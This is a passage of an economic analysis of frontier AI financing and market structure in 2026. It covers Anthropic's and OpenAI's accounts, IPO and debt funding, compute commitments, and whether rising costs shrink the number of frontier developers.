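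Real serving costs are less flexible than the example suggests. Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so a fall in demand would leave it paying for idle chips. When demand exceeds its plans, it has to rent compute at short notice, which it says costs "significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It spent $5.0 billion this way in the third quarter of 2026, about half of the $9.9 billion compute bill reported in The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Anthropic expects to rely more on short-term compute in the near future. Each extra customer may therefore cost more to serve than the average one, at least while chips are scarce.

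### Inference that no customer buys

Some inference is financially similar to training. When a developer runs its own models to write code, design experiments or look for better algorithms, it pays for the compute but does not sell the output. Any return comes later, through a better or cheaper model. This spending is a fixed cost that the developer has to recover from its customers, as it does with training costs.

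Anthropic already uses its models this way on a large scale. Financial Express reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. According to Rijo, Anthropic also warned investors that it might "imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the company's core business plan as having AI systems improve their successors, and thinks Anthropic believes it will lose to its rivals if it fails. These reports do not show how much compute the work uses. A model can write most of a company's code with a small share of the company's chips, and the published accounts do not separate internal use from training.

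Customer demand limits how much inference a developer can sell, but no similar limit applies to how much it can use for research. A company can start another copy of its model for every idea it wants to test, as long as it has chips. Dwarkesh calculates that if a model could do the work of a human software engineer on one H100-class chip, the chip would be worth more than $250,000 a year at current salaries, about fifteen times its current rental price. A developer would then have reason to keep adding copies until returns fell or chips ran out. Returns probably would fall, because many ideas in AI research need large experiments, which would compete with the model copies for chips.

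Suppose the developer in the example spends another $5 billion on AI research done by its own models. At a 50% margin, it now needs $20 billion in revenue to recover its costs, up from $10 billion. If the research halves the cost of serving customers, the margin rises to 75% and the developer needs $13.3 billion. That is still more than before, so on these numbers the research pays for itself only if it also attracts more customers or makes the next model cheaper to develop. A developer might spend the money anyway, because a rival that found the improvement first could undercut its prices.

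## Whether private investors can pay for the build-out

In 2026 the money for chips and data centers came from the profits of older businesses, share sales, lenders, chip and cloud suppliers, and long-term contracts that data center builders can borrow against. These sources differ in cost and in who takes the loss if AI earns less than investors hope.

### Profits from older businesses

The largest sums come from the hyperscalers. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure (spending on lasting assets such as data centers and chips) for 2026, according to a Financial Times count made after their first-quarter results. That would pay for about nineteen typical one-gigawatt data centers at Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion each. The total also includes spending on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

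A company that pays for data centers out of its own profits needs no lender's approval and owes no interest. The money still has a cost, because shareholders could have received it as dividends, but nobody can demand it back on a fixed date. If the data centers earn less than expected, profits fall, but the advertising or software business that paid for them continues.

At least one of the four companies no longer seems able to pay for the build-out from profits alone. In the autumn of 2026, Meta was aiming to raise up to $95 billion in its largest ever share sale, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). Technology shares were falling at the time, so a company that could comfortably pay from profits would have had little reason to sell then, though Meta may want to keep its cash.

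### Share sales

A company that sells new shares never has to repay the money, but its existing owners end up owning a smaller part of the company, and the lower the share price, the smaller that part is. SpaceX, which owns the developer formerly called xAI, listed in June 2026 and raised $75 billion at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. Some reports give $86 billion, probably because they include the extra 15% of shares that the banks running such a sale can usually buy. Oreskovic (2026) points out in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* that SpaceX also makes rockets, so its listing was an imperfect test of what investors will pay for frontier AI.

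Anthropic's listing in November was a better one. The company had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Investors wanted several times that number, so it sold 980 million at $83, for $81.3 billion. The banks then bought another 147 million. Anthropic (2026) put the final total at $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold shares. Seven chip and cloud companies bought a further $26.0 billion of shares at the same price in a private placement, a sale to chosen buyers.

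Anthropic raised about $118 billion, before fees, by selling roughly 8% of itself at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. At half that valuation, it would have had to sell nearly 16% to raise the same sum. A company whose value has been rising quickly can raise money by selling a small stake, but it has to sell a larger one when investors lose confidence, which is when a developer is most likely to need money.

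The sale took place despite some caution among investors. The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026) reports that some had cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion after seeing its finances, and that the cost of AI infrastructure and the sudden departure of Nvidia's chief executive had put pressure on chipmakers' shares. But a company can go public only once, and it must sell any later shares at whatever price the market then offers. SpaceX's shares rose 19% on their first day and then settled close to the offer price, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* (2026).

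The new shareholders got very little control for their money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public, describes a single special share that gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The class of shares held by business partners carries no votes except where the law requires them. A developer that can raise money on these terms has little reason to accept government funding that comes with a say in its decisions.

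### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, while its operating result (revenue minus the cost of running the business) stayed close to zero. The first-quarter results in the table are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter results.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating result | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion | $14.4 billion |
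| Second | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion | $66.3 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | $23.3 billion |

A change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments accounted for $72.4 billion of Anthropic's $80 billion net loss in the first half, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Business Today (2026) attributes the loss largely to the cost of data center computing, but that cannot be right, because Anthropic's entire compute bill for those six months was $8.95 billion.

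A convertible note is a loan that the investor can swap for shares. Suppose an investor lends $1 billion and can swap the loan for shares worth $1 billion. If the shares double in value, the note is worth about $2 billion, and under accounting rules the company must record the extra $1 billion as a loss, although it has paid nobody. Anthropic recorded charges of this kind of $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025, as its valuation climbed. The other shareholders do lose something, because they own a smaller part of the company after the swap, but the charges don't use up cash that could buy chips. thezvi suggests treating the notes as already converted and counting the extra shares instead.

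The operating result is a better guide to whether the business can support its own growth. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on expensive short-term compute and on $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' charitable donations. The donation charges involved no cash, and without them the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the adjusted operating margin, which also excludes share-based pay, fell from 19% to 15%.

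Anthropic's revenue growth also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, when price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. Growth seems to have picked up again in October. The company's run rate reached $81 billion at the end of that month, $10 billion more than a month earlier, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and monthly subscriptions by 12, so one busy month can raise the figure substantially. Multiplying third-quarter revenue by four instead gives $68 billion.

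Anthropic had also spent little of its investors' money. At the end of June 2026 it still held $131.7 billion of the $141.1 billion it had raised since its founding, in cash and short-term investments. The interest alone came to more than $1 billion in six months (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*).

### Borrowing

Lenders don't take a share of the company, but they must be repaid whether or not the models sell. thezvi reports that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and that its junior debt (repaid after other debt) yields around 8.5%. At that rate, $100 billion of debt would cost $8.5 billion a year in interest. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was about $2.5 billion, or $10 billion annualized, so interest would take most of it. Unlike the hyperscalers, a developer at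 this stage can't pay for its share of the build-out mainly with its own debt.

Companies can also lease their equipment from a financial firm, which pays for the chips and lets the company pay for them gradually. SpaceX has signed a $40 billion deal with the investment company Apollo to lease AI chips and servers. Loans and leases from such firms, rather than from banks or the public bond market, are known as private credit. If the payments stop, the financier can take the chips back, but they may not be worth much by then. At the rate of decline that Cottier and colleagues assumed, chips keep only about 37% of their value after three years. A financier therefore has to recover most of the money quickly or rely on the customer's ability to pay.

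Borrowing also became more expensive in 2026. Higher bond yields made investors more cautious, and Reuters linked a global selloff in technology shares to investors' unease about the debt funding the AI boom.

### Money from suppliers

Some of the largest investors in frontier developers also sell them compute. At the end of March 2026, Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth $74.2 billion on paper, in convertible notes and nonvoting shares, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon has since invested another $5 billion and may add up to $20 billion more. Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over about a decade.

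Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it on chips that cost $4 billion to make. The chipmaker gets its $10 billion back as sales, so its $10 billion stake has cost it $4 billion in manufacturing. The developer gets the chips without taking on debt. This is a cheap way to finance a customer, and it can be sound, since the chipmaker gives up chips it could have sold to someone else. But the $10 billion of sales is not evidence that anyone outside the arrangement wanted the chips. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both the value of its stake and a large customer.

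The seven buyers in Anthropic's private placement were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC. They paid $26.0 billion, about a fifth of the total raised in the listing and the placement. Ordinary investors supplied the rest, which is evidence that the industry is not only funding itself. But Anthropic is still closely tied to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which invest in it, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it.

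Microsoft is both a supplier to OpenAI and an investor in it. About 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue (the cost of serving customers) and close to half of its $34 billion in total costs went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

### Contracts that others borrow against

A small data center company with no profits can borrow billions for chips and buildings if an AI developer that lenders trust signs a long contract to pay for the capacity. The developer gets the use of a data center without having to buy one, but owes payments for years.

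Anthropic's promises of this kind total about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. The table lists the largest, which make up about 70% of the total. Most of the table's figures come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

| Supplier | Amount promised | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | about $161 billion | equipment leases |
| Google | about $121 billion | nearly all payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity |
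| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | Anthropic can cancel one lease from 2027 with 90 days' notice |
| Amazon | about $110 billion | runs until 2036, payable regardless of use |
| Nscale and Lambda | up to $86 billion | rental of Nvidia chips until 2033 and 2034 |
| Microsoft | $31 billion | payable regardless of use |

The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic will likely pay under agreements with no fixed dollar amount, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). Most of this would go toward Google's chips. Including these payments, Anthropic expects to spend more than $1 trillion.

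The payments are spread over many years. About $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and a total of $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. That leaves $378 billion for the last three and a quarter years, or about $116 billion a year, which is considerably more than Anthropic's current run rate.

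Anthropic's cash makes this less worrying. It had about $132 billion at the end of September, and the listing and placement brought the total to roughly $250 billion. If it spent all of that on the commitments due by 2030, revenue would have to cover the remaining $198 billion, or about $46 billion a year. It could manage that at its current size if its other costs stayed modest. But it would end the decade with no reserves, about $448 billion of commitments still to pay, and no compute beyond what it has already ordered.

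Anthropic also depends on its suppliers' lenders. It warned investors that if its partners lost access to financing, "contracted capacity may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". A developer with plenty of cash could therefore still run short of compute if a lender refused its supplier a loan.

OpenAI's Stargate venture relies on a similar arrangement. OpenAI announced it in January 2025 with SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, as the other initial shareholders. The partners said they would invest $500 billion in American data centers over four years, starting with $100 billion, and made SoftBank responsible for the finances. Lenders have since supplied much of the construction money for sites that Oracle and other companies build for OpenAI, so the lenders' repayment depends on whether OpenAI can pay its long-term bills.

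### OpenAI's weaker accounts

OpenAI's ability to pay is harder to judge because it has not yet published a prospectus. Cape Fear Advisors reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025, or a loss of $1.60 for each dollar of sales. In the first quarter of 2026, it had revenue of about $5.7 billion and an operating loss of about $7 billion, according to unaudited figures from press reports cited in Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

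OpenAI's planned spending is much larger than its revenue. In November 2025, in the same week as the withdrawn remark about a government backstop, Altman put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. CNBC reported that by February 2026 the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. Even the smaller figure would come to $120 billion a year if spread evenly over five years, nine times OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

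Investors have financed OpenAI despite its losses. A funding round in March 2026 valued it at $852 billion, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Files S-1 With SEC For Proposed IPO*. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, and Reuters expects it to list by early 2027. Altman said the company had postponed the listing to deal with safety concerns. That may be true, since OpenAI paused work on its most capable models more than once in 2026, but a company with losses this large would also have financial reasons to wait.

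A developer with large losses in one year may not need rescuing, however. Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion on revenue of $4.58 billion in 2025, a larger loss relative to revenue than OpenAI's, but it made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. The financing still depends heavily on growth. When Anthropic raised money on the terms it got in November, its quarterly revenue had grown about twelvefold over the previous year.

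### How much revenue the spending requires

Suppose the four hyperscalers spend $725 billion in one year, the assets lose their value evenly over five years, and investors want a return of 10% a year on the money still tied up. The revenue needed in the first year is then

$725 billion ÷ 5 + 10% × $725 billion = $145 billion + $72.5 billion = $217.5 billion.

This leaves out running costs, which Epoch AI puts at $0.9 billion a year for a one-gigawatt site. That would add about $17 billion a year for nineteen sites. Because investors have recovered a fifth of their money by the second year, the revenue needed falls to $203 billion that year and to $159.5 billion in the fifth. Other assumptions give quite different results.

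| Assumption | Revenue needed in the first year |
|---|---|
| Assets last five years, 10% return | $217.5 billion |
| Assets last five years, 15% return | $254 billion |
| Assets last three years, 10% return | $314 billion |
| Half the money buys assets lasting fifteen years, 10% return | $169 billion |

The example covers only one year's spending, but companies keep building. If they spent $725 billion every year, then by the fifth year they would need $942.5 billion a year in revenue on the five rounds of investment combined. If annual spending grew, the figure would be higher.

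The $217.5 billion is the revenue that data center owners need, which is not the same as what people pay for AI models. Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter was $9.9 billion, or about $40 billion a year at that rate. Even if all of it went to the four hyperscalers, it would cover less than a fifth of what they need. The rest has to come from other developers, ordinary cloud customers and the hyperscalers' own products. Some of the return may never appear as AI revenue, for instance if better models help Meta sell more advertising. The calculation is therefore poor evidence that the spending is a mistake, but it shows how much of the hyperscalers' return must come from outside the leading developers.

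### Dependence on continued growth

Private investors have so far paid the full cost of the build-out. Anthropic's listing and placement raised more than $91 billion, enough to cover a year of depreciation and returns on about eight one-gigawatt sites or to buy three outright. Costs in 2026 have not outgrown private money, but they could if a single training cluster costs several hundred billion dollars by 2030, since even a record listing would pay for only part of one.

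The revenue behind these sums may not be secure. Five customers accounted for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many of its customers can cancel at any time, while Anthropic is bound to some suppliers until 2036. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) judges the company's finances to be good, but calculates that its annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the cost of the compute it has promised to buy. If demand for its products is close to saturation, Anthropic could struggle to honour its contracts.

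PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated in June that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with gross margins (after serving costs) of 40% to 50%, to justify its valuation at the time of $965 billion. From a run rate of $81 billion, that means growing by 44% to 54% a year for four years. Anthropic's recent growth has been far faster, and on Tom's Hardware's estimates its margin is already above 50%. But new shareholders paid a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion, over 50% more, and PitchBook calculated that a margin below 35% would cut Anthropic's fair value by 70% to 81%.

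A fall in valuation would hurt every source of money at once, except the hyperscalers' profits. Share sales would raise less, convertible notes would no longer look like a safe route to a profit, suppliers' stakes would lose value, and lenders would have less confidence in the contracts behind their loans. Most of these sources depend on the same expectation of rapid growth in AI revenue, so the forecast that private money will run out depends less on how much money investors have than on whether they keep expecting that growth.

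## Whether high costs reduce the number of frontier developers

Private investors were funding several frontier developers in 2026. The forecast of a state-backed race assumes that rising costs will reduce this number until only a few developers remain for states to fund or direct. Economic theory gives good reasons to expect few developers, but weaker reasons to expect their number to fall.

### Why some industries have few firms

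A natural monopoly is an industry in which one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two firms could. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, and two firms would split that quantity into Q<sub>1</sub> and Q<sub>2</sub>, the condition is

C(Q) < C(Q<sub>1</sub>) + C(Q<sub>2</sub>).

High fixed costs combined with a low cost per customer reduce the number of frontier developers. Suppose a model costs $5 billion to develop and serving every customer in the market costs another $5 billion. One company could supply the market for $10 billion, whereas two companies, each developing its own model, would spend a total of $15 billion. Goldstein and Salib (2026) explain in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that the second company might never enter, because if both sell much the same product, they undercut each other until the price covers only the cost of serving customers, and neither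 recovers its fixed cost. An oligopoly is a less extreme case, in which a few firms make most of the sales.

An industry with high fixed costs can still support more firms as its market grows. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, the economist John Sutton explained why some industries stay concentrated anyway by looking at sunk costs, the money a firm can't get back if it leaves the market. Some sunk costs are exogenous, meaning that technology sets them, as when a factory has to reach a minimum size. Others are endogenous, meaning that firms choose how much to spend, usually to make their product more attractive. Sutton tested his explanation on the European food industry, where the main endogenous cost was advertising, according to *Technological concentrations* (2000), a Times Higher Education review of his later work.

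A textbook model shows why the difference matters. Suppose customers spend a fixed total S, and N identical firms compete over how much to produce. Each then earns S/N<sup>2</sup> before paying its fixed cost F. New firms enter until that profit only just covers the fixed cost, so

N = √(S ÷ F).

A market of $100 billion with a fixed cost of $4 billion has room for five firms. If the market grows to $400 billion and the fixed cost stays the same, it has room for ten. But if spending more makes a better product, a larger market makes that spending more worthwhile. One firm raises its budget to win customers, and the others have to match it. If the fixed cost rises to $16 billion as a result, the larger market still supports only five firms.

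This mechanism works only if spending improves the product and enough customers want the better one. Scaling laws suggest that AI meets the first condition. The second is less certain, since a customer who needs short email summaries may be happy with last year's model. In Sutton's theory, the number of firms falls as a market grows only if budgets grow faster than the market.

### What economists predicted for AI

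Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, made the standard case that frontier AI tends towards natural monopoly. They pointed out that foundation models are expensive to train but can be adapted to many uses, such as writing code, planning holidays and answering customers' questions, so a company that has built one for one purpose can enter other markets cheaply. Leading companies had also secured scarce chips and researchers before anyone else. They noted that a single producer would in principle be most efficient, because rivals duplicate each other's training costs, but that it would have a great deal of market power.

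They predicted that a few firms would dominate the frontier, with intense competition behind it, because the engineers and chips needed to build a model somewhat behind the best were much easier to find.

A year later, in *Concentrating Intelligence*, the same economists described a very different market, in which the leaders' prices barely covered the cost of serving customers (Korinek and Vipra, 2024). They argued that rising training costs reduce the number of developers that a market of a given size can support, but that better models make the market larger. They thought it unclear whether training costs or the market would grow faster.

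Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $3 billion for the generative AI market in 2023. Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI's in the first total about $90 billion, thirty times as much. If the cost of a frontier run grew by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5 a year over the same three years, it rose between 14-fold and 43-fold. The market and the cost seem to have grown at similar rates, in which case the formula predicts little change in the number of firms. This comparison is crude, since two companies are not the whole market and a developer's real fixed cost is its research budget, but it doesn't support the idea that costs have grown faster than the market.

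Goldstein and Salib reject the natural monopoly claim. They accept that only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI operate at the frontier, but argue that training an equally good model six months later is cheap. They also doubt that user data will give leaders a lasting advantage, because developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning in virtual environments that their engineers build. That is a good answer to the comparison with social media, where a large user base makes the product itself more useful. But building good environments also costs money, and Sutton thought that this kind of spending, which firms choose to make to get ahead, would keep an industry concentrated.

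The main disagreement is about how to define the market. Leading developers compete with dozens of followers if customers treat a six-month-old model as a substitute for the newest one, but mostly with each other if customers will pay much more for the newest.

### The count

Vipra and Korinek judged that OpenAI was the sole leader in September 2023, with GPT-4 well ahead of other models and Google DeepMind and Anthropic as OpenAI's nearest rivals. They did not define a distance from the leader, so their assessment is well informed but not a measurement.

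By November 2024, 16 developers had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on LMSYS, a leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers without being told which is which. The distances at the top were small. Points on this leaderboard translate into a chance of winning, given by

P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>−Δ/400</sup>),

where Δ is the difference between two models' scores. OpenAI's best model had 1,340 points, and Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic followed with 1,303, 1,290 and 1,286. The 54 points between OpenAI and Anthropic mean that people would prefer OpenAI's answer about 58% of the time. Counting only developers within 54 points of the best gives four.

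Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests. The table lists developers whose scores were within ten points of the highest in May 2026.

| Developer | Country | Model | Score | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2.7 |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 3.2 |
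| Meta | United States | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 4.2 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 7.8 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.6 Max | 150.2 | 9.2 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 9.4 |

OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain the eight points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so five points is about five months of its progress. At least four developers were within five points, and at least seven were within ten. The order among the top four means little because Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges are wide, and the range for Muse Spark overlaps most of the one for GPT-5.5 Pro.

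The number of developers close to the front thus rose from one in 2023 to about four in 2024 and was still about four in 2026. These figures come from different tests, and a looser cut-off would give higher numbers. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* has the only series here that uses one method throughout, but it covers a broader group. It counts developers that offer the best performance available at some price, which includes makers of cheap models as well as the most capable ones. That number rose from two to eight in three years. The number of developers making language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026.

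### Exits, mergers and entrants

The membership of the leading group has changed more than its size. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have been in it throughout. xAI entered the top three within 17 months of its founding in March 2023, which Korinek and Vipra took as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough could challenge the leaders. Meta was behind in 2023 but among the top four in May 2026. By then xAI's ten-month-old Grok 4 was 12 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro.

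xAI's merger with SpaceX removed an independent company without closing a developer, since SpaceXAI still builds models. Google did something similar on a smaller scale in 2023, when it combined its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, mainly to avoid duplicating work.

Several start-ups gave up the race. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, and paid the company $650 million for a licence to its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google DeepMind made one with Character.AI. Korinek and Vipra suspect that these companies realised how few developers the market could support. The deals are some of the best evidence that high costs can drive developers out, but none of the three start-ups had been a leader, and the number of developers behind the frontier kept growing after they left.

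The entrants that have come closest to the leaders since 2023 are mostly Chinese. Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai each had a model within ten points of the best one in May 2026, and some of the three had support from the Chinese state. Europe's best-known entrant is Mistral, a French company whose investors included Microsoft, Nvidia, Samsung and IBM by late 2024. No European company appears in the table, and the OECD finds that developers in the United States and China make the overwhelming majority of leading models. A lack of money probably helps explain Europe's absence, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the three Chinese companies also had far less money than OpenAI.

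### How followers keep up

Once one developer reaches a given level of ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, slightly above the 147.4 of Grok 4, which xAI had released six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 86 times as much training compute. At Grok 4's cost per operation, Kimi K2.5 would have cost less than $6 million to train. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and the figure for Kimi K2.5 leaves out Moonshot's experiments and staff, but the saving would be large even if the figure were wrong by a factor of ten.

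Customers have also benefited. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or about half each year. A customer's total bill may still rise, because AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, use far more tokens per task than chatbots do.

Followers can also train their models on the outputs of leaders' models. In 2023 researchers at Stanford trained a small model called Alpaca on answers from ChatGPT, and an engineer at Google wrote in a leaked memo that such imitation left neither Google nor OpenAI with a lasting advantage. Vipra and Korinek were sceptical, citing later research which found that such models copied a leader's performance on ordinary questions but lacked its breadth and depth. It isn't known how much imitation has helped today's followers. A leader could limit it by keeping its best model private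 or selling access to only a few customers, a practice that the OECD lists among the risks to competition.

Many followers publish their models as open weights, which means that anyone can download the parameters and run the model. Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the leaders depend on the method:

| Estimate | Lag | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | 3 months | Capabilities Index |
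| Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months | Capabilities Index |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | cyber tasks |

The May estimate of a four-month lag corresponds to an eight-point gap in ability, as large as the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The lag makes the gap seem much smaller because it measures how long ago a closed model first reached the open model's level and ignores how far the leaders have advanced since. *How far behind is open-source AI* (2026) shows the same effect on another index. In June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a GPT model released 3.4 months earlier, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60.

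Open models may lag further behind than Epoch AI estimates. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones whose questions developers have not seen, and suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. Applied to Epoch AI's estimate, that would mean a lag of about eight months. Part of the difference may come from poor hosting rather than weaker models, since testers often run Chinese open models through outside companies.

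Releasing open weights is also a business decision that developers can reverse. Meta released its Llama models openly when it was behind, but it sells access to Muse Spark without releasing the weights. Alibaba publishes some of its Qwen models and keeps others closed. If more followers closed their models as they caught up, there would still be many developers in the second rank, but customers would have fewer models they could run on their own chips.

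### The cost of hardware

Hardware favours companies that are already large. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that the chip market has the lock-in that the model market lacks. Nvidia and the hyperscalers have multi-year contracts with the chip manufacturer TSMC and with memory suppliers, which a new entrant could not copy in a reasonable time. AI chips used 9% of the output of TSMC's 3-nanometre production lines in 2025 and are forecast to use 90% in 2027.

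*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) compares what new and established companies pay to run models, per petabyte of data that passes through the chip's memory. An entrant buying new Nvidia chips in 2026 pays about $0.174, while an established company using old chips it has already paid for can cover its running costs at about $0.054, so the entrant's costs are 3.2 times as high. This somewhat overstates the entrant's disadvantage, because the established company's figure leaves out what it originally paid for its chips. Still, an established company could set its prices near the lower figure for a while to keep a newcomer out.

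A follower can avoid much of this by releasing open weights and letting companies that already own chips run the model. But the follower then gives up most of the revenue, so it has less money to train its next model.

### A thin frontier and a crowded second rank

Vipra and Korinek's 2023 prediction has held up well. A handful of companies lead, and competition behind them is intense. It is less clear whether the companies behind are taking business from the leaders. AI as Normal Technology's *Up the Stack* (August 2026) argues that the leading models are largely undifferentiated and that customers can switch easily, which should squeeze margins. *Are Open Models Catching Up* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, August 2026) says that two Chinese open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth.

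Anthropic's estimated margin rose steeply in the year to mid-2026, even though open models were only a few months behind. This suggests that customers did not yet regard those models as close substitutes. A shortage of compute may explain part of the margin, because a company that can't meet demand has no reason to cut its prices. Anthropic did cut some prices in the third quarter, and its growth slowed.

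The forecast of a state-backed race depends on there being few frontier developers. Being first might become too expensive for private funding, but followers don't bear that cost. A government that wanted to direct frontier development would need to deal with four companies, not 47. The many companies close behind the leaders mostly weaken the forecast, because a government that took over the leaders would control only the latest few months of progress, and private companies would keep selling everything older.

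But a crowded second rank could also help bring the state in by making it unprofitable to lead. In the earlier example, a developer with a 50% margin needed about $830 million a month in revenue to recover the cost of a $5 billion model within a year. If an equally good open model takes away its customers after four months, the developer needs $2.5 billion a month. Investors might then refuse to fund the next model, even though it would benefit everyone who later copied it. Governments have often funded research for this reason. Goldstein and Salib recognise the problem and argue that some market power may be useful in AI because it gives companies a reason to innovate.

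The evidence so far does not support the premise that the number of frontier developers will shrink. The number has held at about four since late 2024 while costs rose steeply, and the companies that gave up were not leaders. The forecast would still work with the weaker premise that the number will stay small, which has much better support. The number would be more likely to fall if costs outgrew private investment, since some of the four would presumably have to stop or merge.

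The number of frontier developers could also fall without any shortage of money. Korinek and Vipra point out that a developer with the best internal models can use them to build the next ones faster, and might eventually leave everyone else behind. Anthropic now uses its models for most of its coding, so if this effect is strong, it should be visible by now. On Epoch AI's general index, open models' lag behind the frontier has grown only from three months to four, which could easily be noise. If the lag kept growing for several releases in a row, that would be a better reason to expect fewer frontier developers than anything in the current count.

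## What happens if investors pull back

If the cost of a frontier model outgrew private investment, some developers would run short of money. The forecast of a state-backed race depends on them turning to the state and the state agreeing to pay. But a developer could instead spend less, which would slow progress at the frontier, or sell itself to a richer company. A state that did step in might rescue the developer and sell it after a few years, or keep it in lasting public ownership. Of these four outcomes, only lasting ownership would clearly let a state set the pace of frontier development.

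### A partial test in autumn 2026

Investors pulled back for a few weeks in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's shares rose from their offer price of $83 to $115.10 on 19 November, their first day of trading. They fell 9% the next day, in a sell-off that also took 5.3% off the Nasdaq index, according to Weinberg's *Anthropic's record IPO fails to calm investor fears over AI spending boom*. On 25 November they touched $73.85. By 3 December they had reached a record $122.18, 47% above the offer price, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*.

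In September, OpenAI wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It has since lowered those targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*. By early November, investors had reportedly committed about $11 billion. OpenAI lost about $13.5 billion from operations in a single quarter, so $20 billion would cover less than five months of losses at that rate. The $1.25 trillion target is still 47% above OpenAI's March valuation. Investors remained willing to fund OpenAI, but with less money and at a lower price than it had sought.

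### Slower spending

A developer that cannot raise new money can still spend what its customers pay. Suppose it has revenue of $20 billion a year and spends $6 billion on serving customers, $4 billion on staff and other costs, and $16 billion on compute for research. It loses $6 billion a year, so without investors it has to cut research compute to $10 billion. A new model that needs $16 billion of research compute then takes about nineteen months instead of twelve, but the company survives without government money.

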